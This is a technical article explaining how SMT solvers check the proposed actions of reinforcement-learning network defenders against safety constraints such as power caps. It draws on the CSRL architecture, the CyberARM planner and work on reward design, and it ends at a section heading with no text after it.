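# SMT Constraint Checking in the Decision Loop of Reinforcement-Learning Cyber Defenders

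## Learned network defence and what makes a defence action unsafe

Autonomous cyber defence uses software that monitors a computer network, decides how to respond to an intrusion and carries out the response without waiting for a person. Much of the research relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A defender trained this way can learn to stop an attack in ways that also damage the network, such as cutting off a server that people depend on or wiping a machine that no intruder touched.

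One remedy is to test each proposed action against written requirements before it reaches the network. Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021) proposed such an architecture, called CSRL, in *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*. CSRL runs these tests with a satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver, a program that determines whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true.

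### The decision problem

In a hypothetical example, a small water utility has six machines: two office workstations, two servers that relay the operators' commands, and two controllers that run the pumps. Either server can relay the commands alone. Detectors on the links between machines score the traffic for odd behaviour, and all of them draw on one limited power supply. An intruder has got into a workstation through a phishing email and wants to take control of the pumps.

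Researchers treat network defence as a sequence of steps. The state is the full condition of the network at one step, including which machines the intruder controls, which services are running, and what legitimate users are doing. At each step the defender takes a defence action, which can be isolating a machine, switching on a detector, reimaging a machine (wiping it and reinstalling it from a clean copy), or doing nothing. Reimaging removes an intruder but also interrupts service. The intruder acts too, by scanning for neighbouring machines, breaking into a server, or using an ordinary account to gain full control of a machine.

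The state then changes, and the defender receives a reward, a number that scores the step. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, gives a typical scale of minus 2 when the intruder compromises a host, minus 1 when the defender restores a host, and plus 0.1 when the defender leaves the network alone.

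An episode is one run of this process from a starting state to an end. Some episodes last a fixed number of steps. In the CSRL experiments, an episode ends when either the attacker holds at least half of all devices or the defender has cleared the attacker from every device.

The policy is the learned rule that maps what the defender observes to a defence action, usually by giving each action a probability. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from step $t$ is

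$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the next reward, $R_{t+2}$ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 10 that occurs fifty steps ahead counts as about 6 in the current decision. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts as about 0.05, so a pump failure that far ahead would hardly affect the choice, even if the current action leads to it.

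This set-up is a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the present state and action. Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, point out that this model has no explicit place for a second player, here the intruder, whereas a Markov game gives each side its own actions and rewards. Most training set-ups avoid this complication by treating the attacker as part of the environment and giving it a fixed script.

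Researchers have a defender learn its rule, rather than having an engineer write it, mostly because there are so many actions to choose from. Palmer and colleagues describe a defender that edits a firewall's access list, where each edit has six fields (source address, destination address, port and so on). They note that even a relatively small network yields thousands of distinct actions.

### Alerts and risk scores in place of the true state

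The defender receives an observation, a short summary of what the monitoring tools report, rather than the network's true state. The full state is far too large to feed to any algorithm, and intruders try to hide the most important part of it, which is whether they control a given machine.

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) shows how little that summary can contain. Its defender protects eight virtual machines running real software, and every five seconds it receives a few facts about each: how many alerts came in, whether the machine is up, and whether a decoy has tripped. Nothing in the feed marks a machine as compromised. An administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks exactly like an intruder's reconnaissance, and a backup job opens a session to the same server the intruder has logged in to, so any rise in alerts could have an innocent explanation.

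In CSRL's simulated network, the observations are risk scores. Each detector on a device's connections rates how anomalous the traffic looks, and the device's score is the mean rating from the detectors that are on. Suppose three detectors on a pump controller would report 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. The same controller would score 0.4 with all three on, 0.25 with only the first two, and 0.7 with only the last.

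The CSRL defender reimages devices whose score passes a threshold. If the threshold is too low, it wipes healthy machines, and if it is too high, it leaves the intruder in place. A stealthy attacker deliberately keeps the scores low. Dutta and colleagues add that only reimaging settles whether a device was compromised, so the defender learns whether the interruption was necessary only after causing it. The formal model is a partially observable Markov decision process, which extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of observations and the probability of each, given the state and the action.

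### How the policy learns

CSRL trains its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced and that many learned defenders use. The idea is simple enough. Run the current policy for a while, note which actions turned out better or worse than expected, make the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so, and keep each change small. The last part matters because the recorded experience comes from the old policy. Squeezing a large change out of one batch of it often wrecks what the policy had already learned. PPO maximises

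$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ for the average over the recorded steps. The ratio $r_t(\theta)$ (not a reward) is the probability of the action taken at step $t$ under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old policy. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better that action did than the policy usually does from the same situation. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Taking the minimum gives the more pessimistic of the two values.

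Suppose the old policy isolated the workstation with probability 0.10, and the action went well, with an advantage of 2. If an update raises the probability to 0.15, the ratio is 1.5 and the unclipped term is 3. The clipped term is 1.2 times 2, or 2.4, and PPO uses the smaller of the two. Raising the probability beyond 0.12 therefore doesn't increase the objective on this step. If the action had gone badly, with an advantage of minus 2, the same update would give minus 3, because the unclipped term would be smaller than the clipped term of minus 2.4.

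Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no clipping or other penalty on large changes, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random. Dutta and colleagues mention that, for a network defender, the small policy changes under clipping also keep a burst of sensor errors from dragging the policy far off course. Clipping limits only how fast a policy changes, so it does not restrict what an action can do to the pumps.

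### Where the training happens

Learning by trial and error on a working network would mean making many mistakes there, so defenders are trained mostly in simulators. The best known is CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, which is used for a series of public contests called the CAGE challenges. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first three. The first two involve a single defender on a small enterprise network, and the third involves a team of defenders on a network of drones. The fourth involves a team on a larger enterprise network. CAGE 2, with 13 hosts and 145 possible defence actions, remains one of the most studied.

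Simulators also have faults, and policies trained in them learn from those faults. *CybORG++* (2024), a repaired version of CAGE 2, lists defence actions in the original that did not work as intended, exploits that did not trigger the intended penalty, and intrusions that never appeared in the defender's observations.

Fewer studies use emulated networks, where real software runs on virtual machines. Preparing such a test takes a lot of work and has little precedent, according to *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes another training simulator. Policies trained in simulation also do not transfer reliably to emulation. Du and Kiekintveld cite the original CybORG report, in which such policies had a success rate of only 66% on the matching emulator.

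Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, ran one of the larger trials, on 37 virtual machines under a two-hour automated attack. The earlier emulated tests that they found had used fewer than ten hosts. Their defenders could power a machine off or block its traffic. A hand-written rule stopped the attack reliably but caused a large loss of availability because it acted on every alert. One learned policy consistently had lower combined losses than that rule, and five human operators did better than either.

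Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. However, scripted playbooks already routinely isolate and reimage machines without human involvement when a known attack signature appears.

### Unsafe actions

A defence action is unsafe when its effect on the protected system breaks a requirement that the system's owner has set, even if the action stops the intruder completely.

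In the water utility example, a technician changes the pumping schedule, traffic to one controller looks odd, and the controller's risk score rises above the threshold. The defender reimages the controller even though there was no intruder on it, and a pump runs without control until the reinstallation finishes.

Now suppose one of the two servers is down for maintenance and the intruder reaches the other. Isolating that server disconnects the intruder, but it also disconnects the operators. An hour earlier, with both servers running, the same command would have been safe because the utility could have spared one server. A fixed list of banned commands is therefore inadequate, since whether a command is safe depends on the state of the system when the defender gives it.

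In the third case, the defender interrupts nothing at first but switches on more detectors than the power supply can support. Each detector improves the defender's view and draws 3 units of power, and the supply can spare 10. Three detectors use 9 units, and a fourth raises the total to 12. CSRL's test network has such a limit, and its detectors cannot all run at once.

The defender can foresee some of these three problems better than others. It has a record of which servers are up, and it can add up or at least estimate the power draw, but it cannot see whether the controller is healthy until after the reimaging. A requirement about healthy machines is therefore harder to check in advance than the other two. CSRL tests some requirements before an action and others after it.

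### A price and a prohibition

The usual way to discourage unsafe defence actions is to penalise them in the reward. In Du and Kiekintveld's network, the reward subtracts points both for the attacker's progress and for isolating a machine with active users, and the defender receives only the total. This is a problem because the defender can accept more of one harm in exchange for less of the other.

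This example puts invented numbers on the second case above and ignores discounting. The first server will be back in four steps. Stopping the attack adds 100 to the reward, and each step without a working server subtracts 10. Isolating the last server is certain to stop the attack and scores 100 − 40 = 60. Killing the intruder's process and leaving the server connected subtracts 2 and works half the time, for an expected score of 50 − 2 = 48. Training therefore pushes the policy towards isolation, even though the utility's rule is that at least one server must always stay reachable.

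Raising the service penalty above 13 points a step makes the permitted action score higher than the forbidden one, isolation. But if someone later decides that a successful attack on the pumps is twice as bad and sets the reward for stopping one at 200, isolation scores higher again until the penalty passes 25.5. The forbidden action scores higher whenever its extra security gain exceeds its extra service penalty, so changing either amount can reverse the ranking.

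There is little reason to trust the penalties in actual use. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) examined two popular simulators in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator, deducts 10 points for isolating a machine and 1 for restoring it, and they found no clear justification for either figure. CAGE 2 deducts 1 point for reimaging a machine, which it calls Restore, and 10 when the attacker disrupts the operational server, the attacker's ultimate target. With those penalties, a Restore raises the expected score if it lowers the chance of a single disruption by more than 10 percentage points.

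Bates and colleagues used PPO to train defenders on that reward in a corrected, faster copy of CAGE 2. Although the reward penalised Restore, the defenders used it about 86 times per 100-step episode, including about 12 times on the operational server.

Penalties can also fail to match the harm they represent. Rice and colleagues found that the CAGE 4 simulator deducts one point for a Restore that it discards because the defending agent is still busy, the same as for one that runs.

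Bates and colleagues make a fair case that a better reward helps, but the one described here changed the mix of harms without making any particular harm impossible. It has no penalties and gives one point for each step in which the network is uncompromised and the attacker is still confined to the user machines. Defenders trained on it restored the operational server about 0.4 times an episode instead of 12. However, they still used Restore 66 times in all, and the attacker disrupted the operational server more often, 0.28 times an episode against 0.03.

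A stronger reply is to set the penalty so high that no security gain could outweigh it. If rewards have an upper limit, this works in theory for an exactly optimal policy, but a trained policy is only approximately optimal. It must incur the penalty during training to learn from it, and a violation that happens one time in a hundred adds only a hundredth of its penalty to the average. Large reward values may also disrupt learning. Bates and colleagues found that adding a constant to every reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged, was enough to make the updates highly ineffective in a standard version of PPO. Adding a constant is different from imposing one huge penalty, but the result is a reason to doubt that huge penalties are harmless.

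A constraint is a requirement written as a formula that must hold. It rules out any action that violates it, however large the gain. The reward still ranks the remaining actions. CSRL's test network has both. Its reward penalizes reimaging any device, with an extra penalty if the device is healthy, but has no term for the detectors' energy use. The energy limit exists only as a constraint, so a policy trained on the reward alone would get no signal to save power.

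## How a defence requirement becomes a formula a solver can check

An engineer at the water utility would say that the detectors must not draw more power than the supply can spare. CSRL's SMT solver can check this requirement only once it is a formula with unknowns, such as which detectors are on.

### Boolean satisfiability

In the simplest formulas, each unknown is either true or false. Let $A$ stand for "the operators can reach the first server" and $B$ for "the operators can reach the second server". The rule that the operators must always be able to reach at least one server is $A \lor B$, where $\lor$ means "or".

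Take the earlier case in which the first server is down for maintenance and the policy proposes to isolate the second. The maintenance adds $\neg A$ ("not $A$") and the action adds $\neg B$. With $\land$ for "and", the whole formula is

$$(A \lor B) \land \neg A \land \neg B$$

No combination of values makes this formula true, so the defender should block the isolation. If the first server were running, the formula would be $(A \lor B) \land A \land \neg B$, which is true when $A$ is true and $B$ is false.

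Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT. Two unknowns have four combinations of values, but fifty have more than a quadrillion, so a SAT solver doesn't try them one by one. It sets one unknown, works out which other values follow, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It also adds a rule to the formula that excludes the combination of values that caused the contradiction, so it doesn't try that combination again.

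### Adding arithmetic

The power limit involves numbers, which plain SAT does not have. SMT allows statements such as $x + y \le 10$ inside the formula, together with a theory that fixes what the symbols mean. Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues (2021), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, show why the theory matters with the formula

$$x < y \land \neg(x < y + 0)$$

If "+" and "0" could mean anything, some interpretation would make the formula true, but in ordinary arithmetic adding 0 changes nothing, so the formula contradicts itself.

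SMT has theories for many kinds of data, including arrays and strings, but power limits and minimum numbers of detectors need only linear arithmetic. In linear arithmetic, a formula can add unknowns and multiply them by fixed numbers, but cannot multiply one unknown by another. If a detector's power draw is the traffic volume times the energy per packet, the formula is linear as long as one of the two is a known number.

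An engineer has good reason to keep requirements linear. Barrett and colleagues report that a solver can decide a set of linear statements about real numbers in polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For whole numbers the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case. If the formula multiplies unknown whole numbers together, no procedure can decide every case. If it multiplies unknown real numbers, the problem is still decidable, but the worst-case time is doubly exponential.

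### How the solver alternates between logic and arithmetic

Most SMT solvers split the work between a SAT solver, which handles "and", "or" and "not", and a theory solver, which handles the arithmetic. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett and Tinelli, 2018), the survey that Dutta and colleagues cite, calls this the lazy approach.

Take the utility's detectors, which draw 3 units each from a supply that can spare 10, and suppose that the defender must run either three or four of them. With $e$ for the total draw, the formula is

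$$(e = 12 \lor e = 9) \land e \le 10$$

The solver first replaces each arithmetic statement with a true-or-false placeholder: $P$ for $e = 12$, $Q$ for $e = 9$ and $R$ for $e \le 10$. The SAT solver works only on $(P \lor Q) \land R$, and it may set $P$ and $R$ to true and $Q$ to false. The theory solver translates this assignment back into arithmetic, finds that $e$ cannot be both 12 and at most 10, and returns the conflicting pair. The solver then adds $\neg(P \land R)$ to the formula, which rules out that pair.

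The SAT solver's next proposal has $Q$ and $R$ true and $P$ false. The value 9 fits, so the answer is sat. If the SAT solver had run out of proposals first, the answer would have been unsat.

The theory solver can find conflicts in linear arithmetic by removing the unknowns one at a time. Suppose the detectors' draw $x$ is above 4 and below the supply's capacity $y$, and $y$ is below 3. Combining $4 < x$ with $x < y$ gives $4 < y$, which no longer contains $x$. Combining $4 < y$ with $y < 3$ gives $4 < 3$, which is false, so the three original statements conflict. This method is called Fourier–Motzkin elimination. Barrett and Tinelli use it as an illustration but note that each removal can add a quadratic number of new statements. In practice, solvers usually use methods based on the simplex algorithm, a standard technique for linear optimisation.

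Modern solvers also check the arithmetic while the SAT solver builds its proposal, and abandon the proposal as soon as a conflict appears. The main alternative, the eager approach, first translates the whole problem into one large true-or-false formula, then gives it to an ordinary SAT solver.

### Sat, unsat and unknown

The solver returns sat if some values make the formula true, unsat if none do, and unknown if it stops without deciding.

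When the solver returns sat, it can also return a model, which is a set of values that satisfies the formula. A defender can use the model as instructions, since it lists which detectors to switch on.

When a formula is unsatisfiable, many solvers can return an unsat core, a subset of its constraints that cannot all be true at once. Resolving the conflict requires changing at least one constraint in the core. The core is not always the smallest possible, and a formula can contain several separate conflicts, so resolving one may reveal another.

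A solver usually returns "unknown" because it ran out of time or because the formula belongs to a class that no procedure can always decide, such as integer arithmetic in which variables are multiplied together. This result doesn't indicate whether the action meets the requirement. A defender that took the action anyway would in effect be skipping the check, so its designers need to choose a fallback action in advance.

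### Four detectors and a power cap

Dutta and colleagues describe CSRL's pre-execution constraints in words but do not give the formulas or name the solver. One limits the expected energy use of the active detectors at any time, and the other requires a minimum number of active detectors on each device. The encoding below is one plausible version, and all its numbers are invented.

A pump controller has four detectors, which draw 2, 3, 4 and 6 units of power. At least two must be on, and together they may draw at most 10 units. The first and fourth are currently on and draw 8 units. The policy proposes to raise the detector ratio slightly, which here means going from two active detectors to three. As in CSRL, the policy chooses only the size of the increase, not which detectors to use.

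Let $d_i$ be 1 if detector $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The solver has to make all of these true at once:

$$d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4 = 3 \quad \text{(the action)}$$

$$d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4 \ge 2 \quad \text{(the minimum)}$$

$$2d_1 + 3d_2 + 4d_3 + 6d_4 \le 10 \quad \text{(the cap)}$$

There are four ways to have three detectors on:

| Detectors on | Units drawn | Within the cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
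| 1, 2, 3 | 9 | yes |
| 1, 2, 4 | 11 | no |
| 1, 3, 4 | 12 | no |
| 2, 3, 4 | 13 | no |

The solver returns sat, with a model in which the first three detectors are on and the fourth is off. To match it, the defender must switch off the fourth detector and switch on the second and third. Keeping the two detectors already running and adding another would draw at least 11 units.

If the utility defined the action as "keep what is on and add one more", the formula would also need $d_1 = 1$ and $d_4 = 1$, and the solver would return unsat. The same policy output can therefore pass or fail depending on how an engineer defines the action.

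If a pump needs more power and the cap falls to 8 units, the solver returns unsat, because even the three detectors that draw the least power use 9 units together. The unsat core consists of the action and the cap. It does not include the minimum, so lowering that would not help. The current two detectors draw exactly 8 units and still meet both requirements, so the defender can leave them as they are.

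If the cap falls to 4, even the two detectors that draw the least exceed it, at 5 units combined, so no action can satisfy both the minimum and the cap. The solver might return those two constraints as the core. But the action also conflicts with the cap, and the solver might return that pair instead, wrongly suggesting that a different action could pass.

To find out whether the action caused the unsat result, the defender can remove it from the formula and run the solver again. If the result is still unsat, the requirements contradict each other and a person has to relax one of them. Without this second query, the defender could keep rejecting actions even though no action could pass.

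### Some way and every outcome

In the example, the solver searched for at least one set of detectors that would carry out the action within the limits. CSRL's check has the same form. Dutta and colleagues describe it as verifying whether any subset of the detectors can satisfy all the constraints.

A sat answer means only that there is a permitted way to carry out the action, so the defender must use the detectors in the solver's model or another set that meets the constraints. If it switched on detectors 1, 2 and 4, it would exceed the cap even though the action had been approved. Dutta and colleagues do not explain how CSRL selects the detectors after an action passes the check.

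When something outside the defender's control can vary, it also matters whether the requirement holds in every possible outcome. In CSRL's test network, a detector's energy use depends on how much computation it does. Suppose each detector in the example can draw up to half a unit more or less than its usual amount, and the cap is again 10. Let $e_i$ be the actual draw of detector $i$.

Adding the $e_i$ as further unknowns to the same query would let the solver choose the draws as well as the detectors, including any draws that satisfy the formula. It could accept detectors 1, 2 and 4, even though they usually draw 11 units, because they would draw only 9.5 if each drew half a unit less than usual.

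The way to cover every outcome is to fix the detectors and ask the solver for a violation. For detectors 1, 2 and 3, the query is

$$1.5 \le e_1 \le 2.5 \ \land\ 2.5 \le e_2 \le 3.5 \ \land\ 3.5 \le e_3 \le 4.5 \ \land\ e_1 + e_2 + e_3 > 10$$

The last part of the formula negates the cap, so a sat result means the plan can exceed it. Draws of 2.4, 3.4 and 4.4 add up to 10.2, so the formula is satisfiable, and the model is a concrete case in which the plan fails. If the draws varied by only 0.3 units, the total could never exceed 9.9, so the result would be unsat and the cap would hold for every draw in those ranges.

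The method relies on the fact that a statement is true in every case exactly when its negation is true in none. Barrett and Tinelli describe the same step in model checking, a way of verifying hardware and software designs. To test whether a property holds in every state a system can reach, engineers use the solver to search for a run that starts in an allowed state and ends in one where the property fails.

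Finding a set of detectors that works in every outcome combines both questions and is harder in general. The formula then has the form "there is a choice of detectors such that, for all outcomes, the cap holds". According to Barrett and Tinelli, most SMT research concerns formulas without "there is" or "for all".

In this example, the total is highest when every detector draws its maximum, so replacing the usual draws with the maximums of 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 6.5 gives an ordinary query again. Even the three detectors with the lowest maximums now need 10.5 units, so the answer is unsat, although the same action passed with the usual draws.

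Before an action is executed, CSRL checks its expected energy use, so an action can pass and still exceed the limit. A second check after execution compares the actual energy use with the limit.

### Asking the solver for the whole plan

A solver can also choose the defence itself, instead of only testing an action the policy has chosen. *Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, 2021), a dissertation by the CSRL paper's lead author, describes a solver-based planner called CyberARM. It selects security products for an organisation, such as web filters or patch-management tools, within a budget.

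The unknowns are again yes-or-no choices. $S_w$ is 1 if the plan includes product $w$ and 0 if it does not, and $C_w$ is the product's cost. Every plan has to satisfy three constraints:

$$C = \sum_w C_w S_w \le B$$

$$R_{\text{left}} \le R_{\text{max}}$$

$$\frac{(R_0 - R_{\text{left}}) - C}{C} \ge \text{ROI}_{\text{min}}$$

The first constraint keeps the total cost $C$ within the budget $B$. The second keeps the remaining risk at or below the level the organisation accepts. The third sets a minimum return on investment, which is the value of the risk removed minus $C$, divided by $C$, with $R_0$ as the risk before any spending. An organisation can add its own rules, for example that at least 40% of the money must go to products that prevent attacks, or that defences must operate at three or more layers.

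CyberARM calculates the remaining risk by multiplying the failure rates of all the products an attack technique has to get past. If one product stops the technique 60% of the time and another stops it 50% of the time, the technique gets past both 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5). This assumes the products fail independently, which is doubtful when two of them depend on the same list of known threats. The formula also multiplies unknowns together, so it is not linear as written.

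A solver's basic answer is yes or no, but an organisation wants the best plan for its money. CyberARM gets closer to that plan by running Z3, a widely used SMT solver, repeatedly. It starts with a shortlist of the best-value product against each serious attack technique, and Z3 searches for a plan that meets the constraints. If Z3 finds one, CyberARM stores it, raises the required return by one, allows one more product per technique and runs Z3 again. CyberARM stops at the first unsat answer and returns the last stored plan.

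Dutta has CyberARM lengthen the shortlist one step at a time because a binary search would produce more unsat cases, and in his experiments, proving that no plan existed took longer on average than finding one. The final unsat answer rules out a better plan only among the shortlisted products, so CyberARM's result may not be the best plan available.

In one test, Dutta created a synthetic organisation with 5,000 assets, such as servers and routers. The budget was $505,700, the organisation would accept at most 30% of the original risk, and the minimum return was 15. Other rules set minimum shares of spending, including 40% for protection. After 189 seconds, CyberARM produced a plan that cost $505,300, left 24.9% of the risk, had a return of 20.5 and put 51% of the money into protection.

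Dutta describes the growth in CyberARM's solving time as approximately quadratic in the number of assets. Solving took about 30 times as long with 6,010 assets as with 1,010.

Tight requirements also slowed the solver, so problem size alone is a poor guide to how long a query will take. When the acceptable risk was only 5% above the lowest achievable risk, CyberARM found a plan for 2,000 assets but not for 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000. Widening that margin from 10% to 15% cut the solving time sharply, but widening it beyond 20% made little difference. Tightening the budget had almost no effect until it was about 35% below the total cost of all shortlisted products, after which the solving time rose quickly.

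CyberARM found no plan within 600 seconds for 10,000 or 15,000 assets when it treated the organisation as a single problem. Dutta therefore split the assets into up to five groups of similar total risk, gave each group part of the budget and solved each one separately. He reports that this took under 100 seconds for 15,000 assets. The resulting plan was slightly worse, with a remaining risk at most about 3% higher.

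The detector check is much smaller because the policy has already chosen the action. The solver has only four yes-or-no unknowns, whereas CyberARM has one for each shortlisted product on each asset. Dutta and colleagues keep CSRL's policy and solver separate because, they argue, building every requirement into the optimiser would make it harder for the policy to converge and might make the computation infeasible.

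A planner also needs far more knowledge to be written down. CyberARM requires estimates of how likely each attack technique is, how well each product stops it and how much each asset is worth. Dutta and colleagues criticise earlier constraint-based planners for relying on fixed models of quantities that are very hard to estimate.

The detector check needs only the detectors' power use and the limits, so it does not test whether an extra detector will help catch the intruder. The policy still decides that, and a useless action will pass the check if it stays within the limits.

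## Checks before and after an action in the 2021 CSRL architecture

CSRL tests requirements twice in each time step, before the defender executes an action and after the results are known. Dutta and colleagues also include a component that adds new requirements when the same kind of bad outcome keeps happening.

### One time step

Each time step begins with state characterisation. CSRL turns the latest observations into the description of the network that the policy uses. In the water utility, this description might contain the machines' risk scores and a list of the detectors that are on. The policy then proposes a defence action. Suppose it proposes a third detector on a pump controller, which would raise the expected power draw to 9 units, but the supply can spare only 8.

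The solver checks the proposed action against the pre-execution constraints before anything changes on the network. Here it returns unsat, so CSRL blocks the action, sends the learning algorithm a penalty and has the policy propose another action within the same time step. On a working network, each rejected proposal gives the intruder a little more time to act, because a real intruder doesn't wait its turn as a simulated attacker does.

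The policy now proposes leaving the detectors as they are, with an expected power use of 8 units. The proposal passes, and the defender executes it. The attacker then makes a move, such as scanning the servers from the workstation it controls. The monitoring tools report new observations, and CSRL tests the post-execution constraints against them. The policy receives the ordinary reward for the step if the power meter reads 7.9 units, but a penalty if it reads 8.3, because the detectors have already exceeded the limit.

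The step ends with the policy update. PPO learns from small batches of recorded steps, so the penalty for a blocked proposal usually does not change the policy before the next proposal, although Dutta and colleagues describe the updates as immediate.

An action that fails the check before execution is not run on the network, whereas a failed check afterwards only produces a penalty. The penalty doesn't switch off a detector, so an overload lasts until the policy proposes an action that ends it or the draw happens to fall.

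The attacker also moves between the action and the later check, so the defender's action is not always the cause when that check fails. Detectors use more energy when they do more computation, so an intruder who sent a burst of traffic past them could perhaps push the power draw over the limit. The policy would then receive a penalty for an action that would otherwise have been fine.

### Which requirements wait until after execution

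Dutta and colleagues check some constraints only after execution because the action's effects are uncertain. For this reason, a rule against reimaging healthy controllers would have to be checked afterward. They delay checking other constraints because there are too many to test before the defender has to act.

Lack of time is a weaker reason than missing information for postponing a constraint check until after the action. No solver can supply facts the defender doesn't have, but a check postponed only for lack of time might have blocked the action. An engineer deciding which checks to postpone should therefore first consider how much damage a violation would do. If there is time for only one more check before the action, a rule that keeps the pumps running should come before one about log files.

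Checking constraints after an action takes much less computation than checking them before it. Before execution, the solver has to search for a set of detectors that fits the limits. After execution, the defender knows which detectors ran and how much power they drew, so it can test the limit by adding up a few measured numbers. A computer can do this for thousands of simple constraints almost instantly. A search is needed only where measurements are missing.

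Dutta's tests of the CyberARM planner give some support to the worry about numbers. He started with three basic constraints, then added rules on how to divide the spending. The added rules hardly changed the solving time up to about 2,000 assets, but lengthened it beyond that. CyberARM searches for a complete plan, so its times are a poor guide to how long it would take to check one action.

CSRL tests some constraints, including the energy limit, on predicted values before an action and on measured values after it. The second test catches cases where the prediction was too low.

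Repeated failures of the later test can also show that the estimates are wrong. Suppose the solver approves a set of detectors estimated at 9 units under a cap of 10, but the meter repeatedly reads 10.4. Penalties make the policy less likely to propose that set, but the solver will approve it every time until someone corrects the estimates. The check before execution would then block it.

### Keeping the solver outside the optimiser

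CSRL does not limit training to policies that satisfy every requirement. Dutta and colleagues expect that building all the requirements into the optimiser would slow or prevent convergence, and they argue that requirements kept outside it can be changed without rewriting its objective.

CyberARM partly tests the argument about computation. It gives the solver every requirement at once, and for 10,000 assets it found a plan within 600 seconds only when Dutta split the problem into smaller ones. That is a good reason not to use a solver to plan the whole defence at every step. However, CyberARM has no learned policy, so its timeouts are not evidence that a policy trained with built-in constraints would fail to converge.

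Separation also adds computation, because the solver must run at least once in every training step. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per query, a million steps would need nearly three hours of solving, which seems manageable for small formulas like the detector check. At one second per query, they would need more than eleven days. Every rejected proposal adds another query.

The argument about changing requirements is stronger. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) make a similar case in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* for a separate component called a shield, which permits only actions from which the system can still keep a stated safety property. They argue that a clear boundary lets designers deal with safety and learning performance separately. The shield's guarantee also depends very little on how the learning algorithm works.

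The boundary is less clean in CSRL because the policy learns from the penalties. Suppose the utility upgrades its power supply and the cap rises from 8 units to 12. An engineer changes one number, and the solver accepts three detectors from the next query onwards. But the policy has learned from earlier penalties to avoid proposing three detectors, and nothing in its observations or rewards reflects the change unless it happens to propose three again.

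If the cap falls instead, the policy keeps proposing actions that were fine the day before and now fail. The solver blocks them from the first query, which is an advantage over a requirement that exists only in the reward. An engineer can therefore change a CSRL requirement without rewriting the objective, but after a change like this one, the policy needs more training before its proposals fit the new rule.

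### Learning new constraints from bad outcomes

Dutta writes in his dissertation that some requirements depend on how the environment behaves, so operators can discover them only after the system is running. For these cases, CSRL has a constraint learner that looks for recurring bad outcomes and infers a new constraint after a fixed number of similar events.

Suppose the water pressure drops whenever the defender reimages both pump controllers in the same step. With the number set at five, the learner would add a rule against reimaging both at once after the fifth drop. From then on, the solver could check actions against the rule before execution. A lower number would expose customers to fewer pressure drops before the rule is added, but it would also make false rules more likely.

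Coincidence alone can produce a false rule. Say the pressure drops in 5% of steps because of old pipes, whatever the defender does. If the defender switches on a detector 200 times, about ten of those steps will include a pressure drop. A learner that counts only the bad outcomes would have a 97% chance of seeing at least five and wrongly treating the detector as the cause. To avoid this, the learner would have to compare how often the pressure drops with and without the action.

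A false rule is also hard to get rid of, because once the solver blocks the action, the defender never executes it again and so never collects the uneventful cases that would show the rule was wrong. Several false rules together could conflict with the real requirements and leave no action that passes.

An intruder could deliberately teach the learner a false rule just by causing a fault each time the defender switched on the detector most likely to expose the intruder. After enough faults, the learner would forbid the detector and the solver would enforce the ban.

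Dutta acknowledges a similar risk in another part of his dissertation, where a defence against traffic floods learns to predict the attacker's next move. He tested the predictor against attackers who sometimes acted at random to mislead it. After each spell of deception, its errors fell quickly but stayed elevated for a while because it could not detect exactly when the deception had ended. He did not test subtler deception, and he concedes that a sophisticated attacker might poison the learning slowly, with deviations too small to notice. The predictor forecasts attacks rather than inferring constraints, but in both cases an intruder can shape the data used for learning.

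Dutta and colleagues leave open how much confidence the learner should have in a constraint before adopting it. No single threshold will suit every rule. If the suspected harm is a burst pipe, blocking an action after one event may be sensible even though the rule is probably false. Before adopting a rule that would disable a useful detector, the utility would want far more evidence and perhaps an engineer's approval.

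Later work restricts what the system learns or how it may use what it has learned. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds its shield while the learner interacts with the environment, by inferring a state machine that models how the environment moves from one condition to another. People still write the safety requirement, so a coincidence can make the shield's model of an action's effects wrong but cannot add a new requirement.

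*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to CSRL's learner, since it derives limits on a defender's actions from security data. Its system first learns a structural causal model of which events cause which others, then permits only investigative steps that fit the model. A score determines whether the system acts alone or hands the decision to a person. A causal model is a better defence against coincidence than a count of bad outcomes, if the model is right. However, the data still come from a network that the intruder can influence, so the option of calling in a person is valuable.

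### The claimed guarantee and the delivered one

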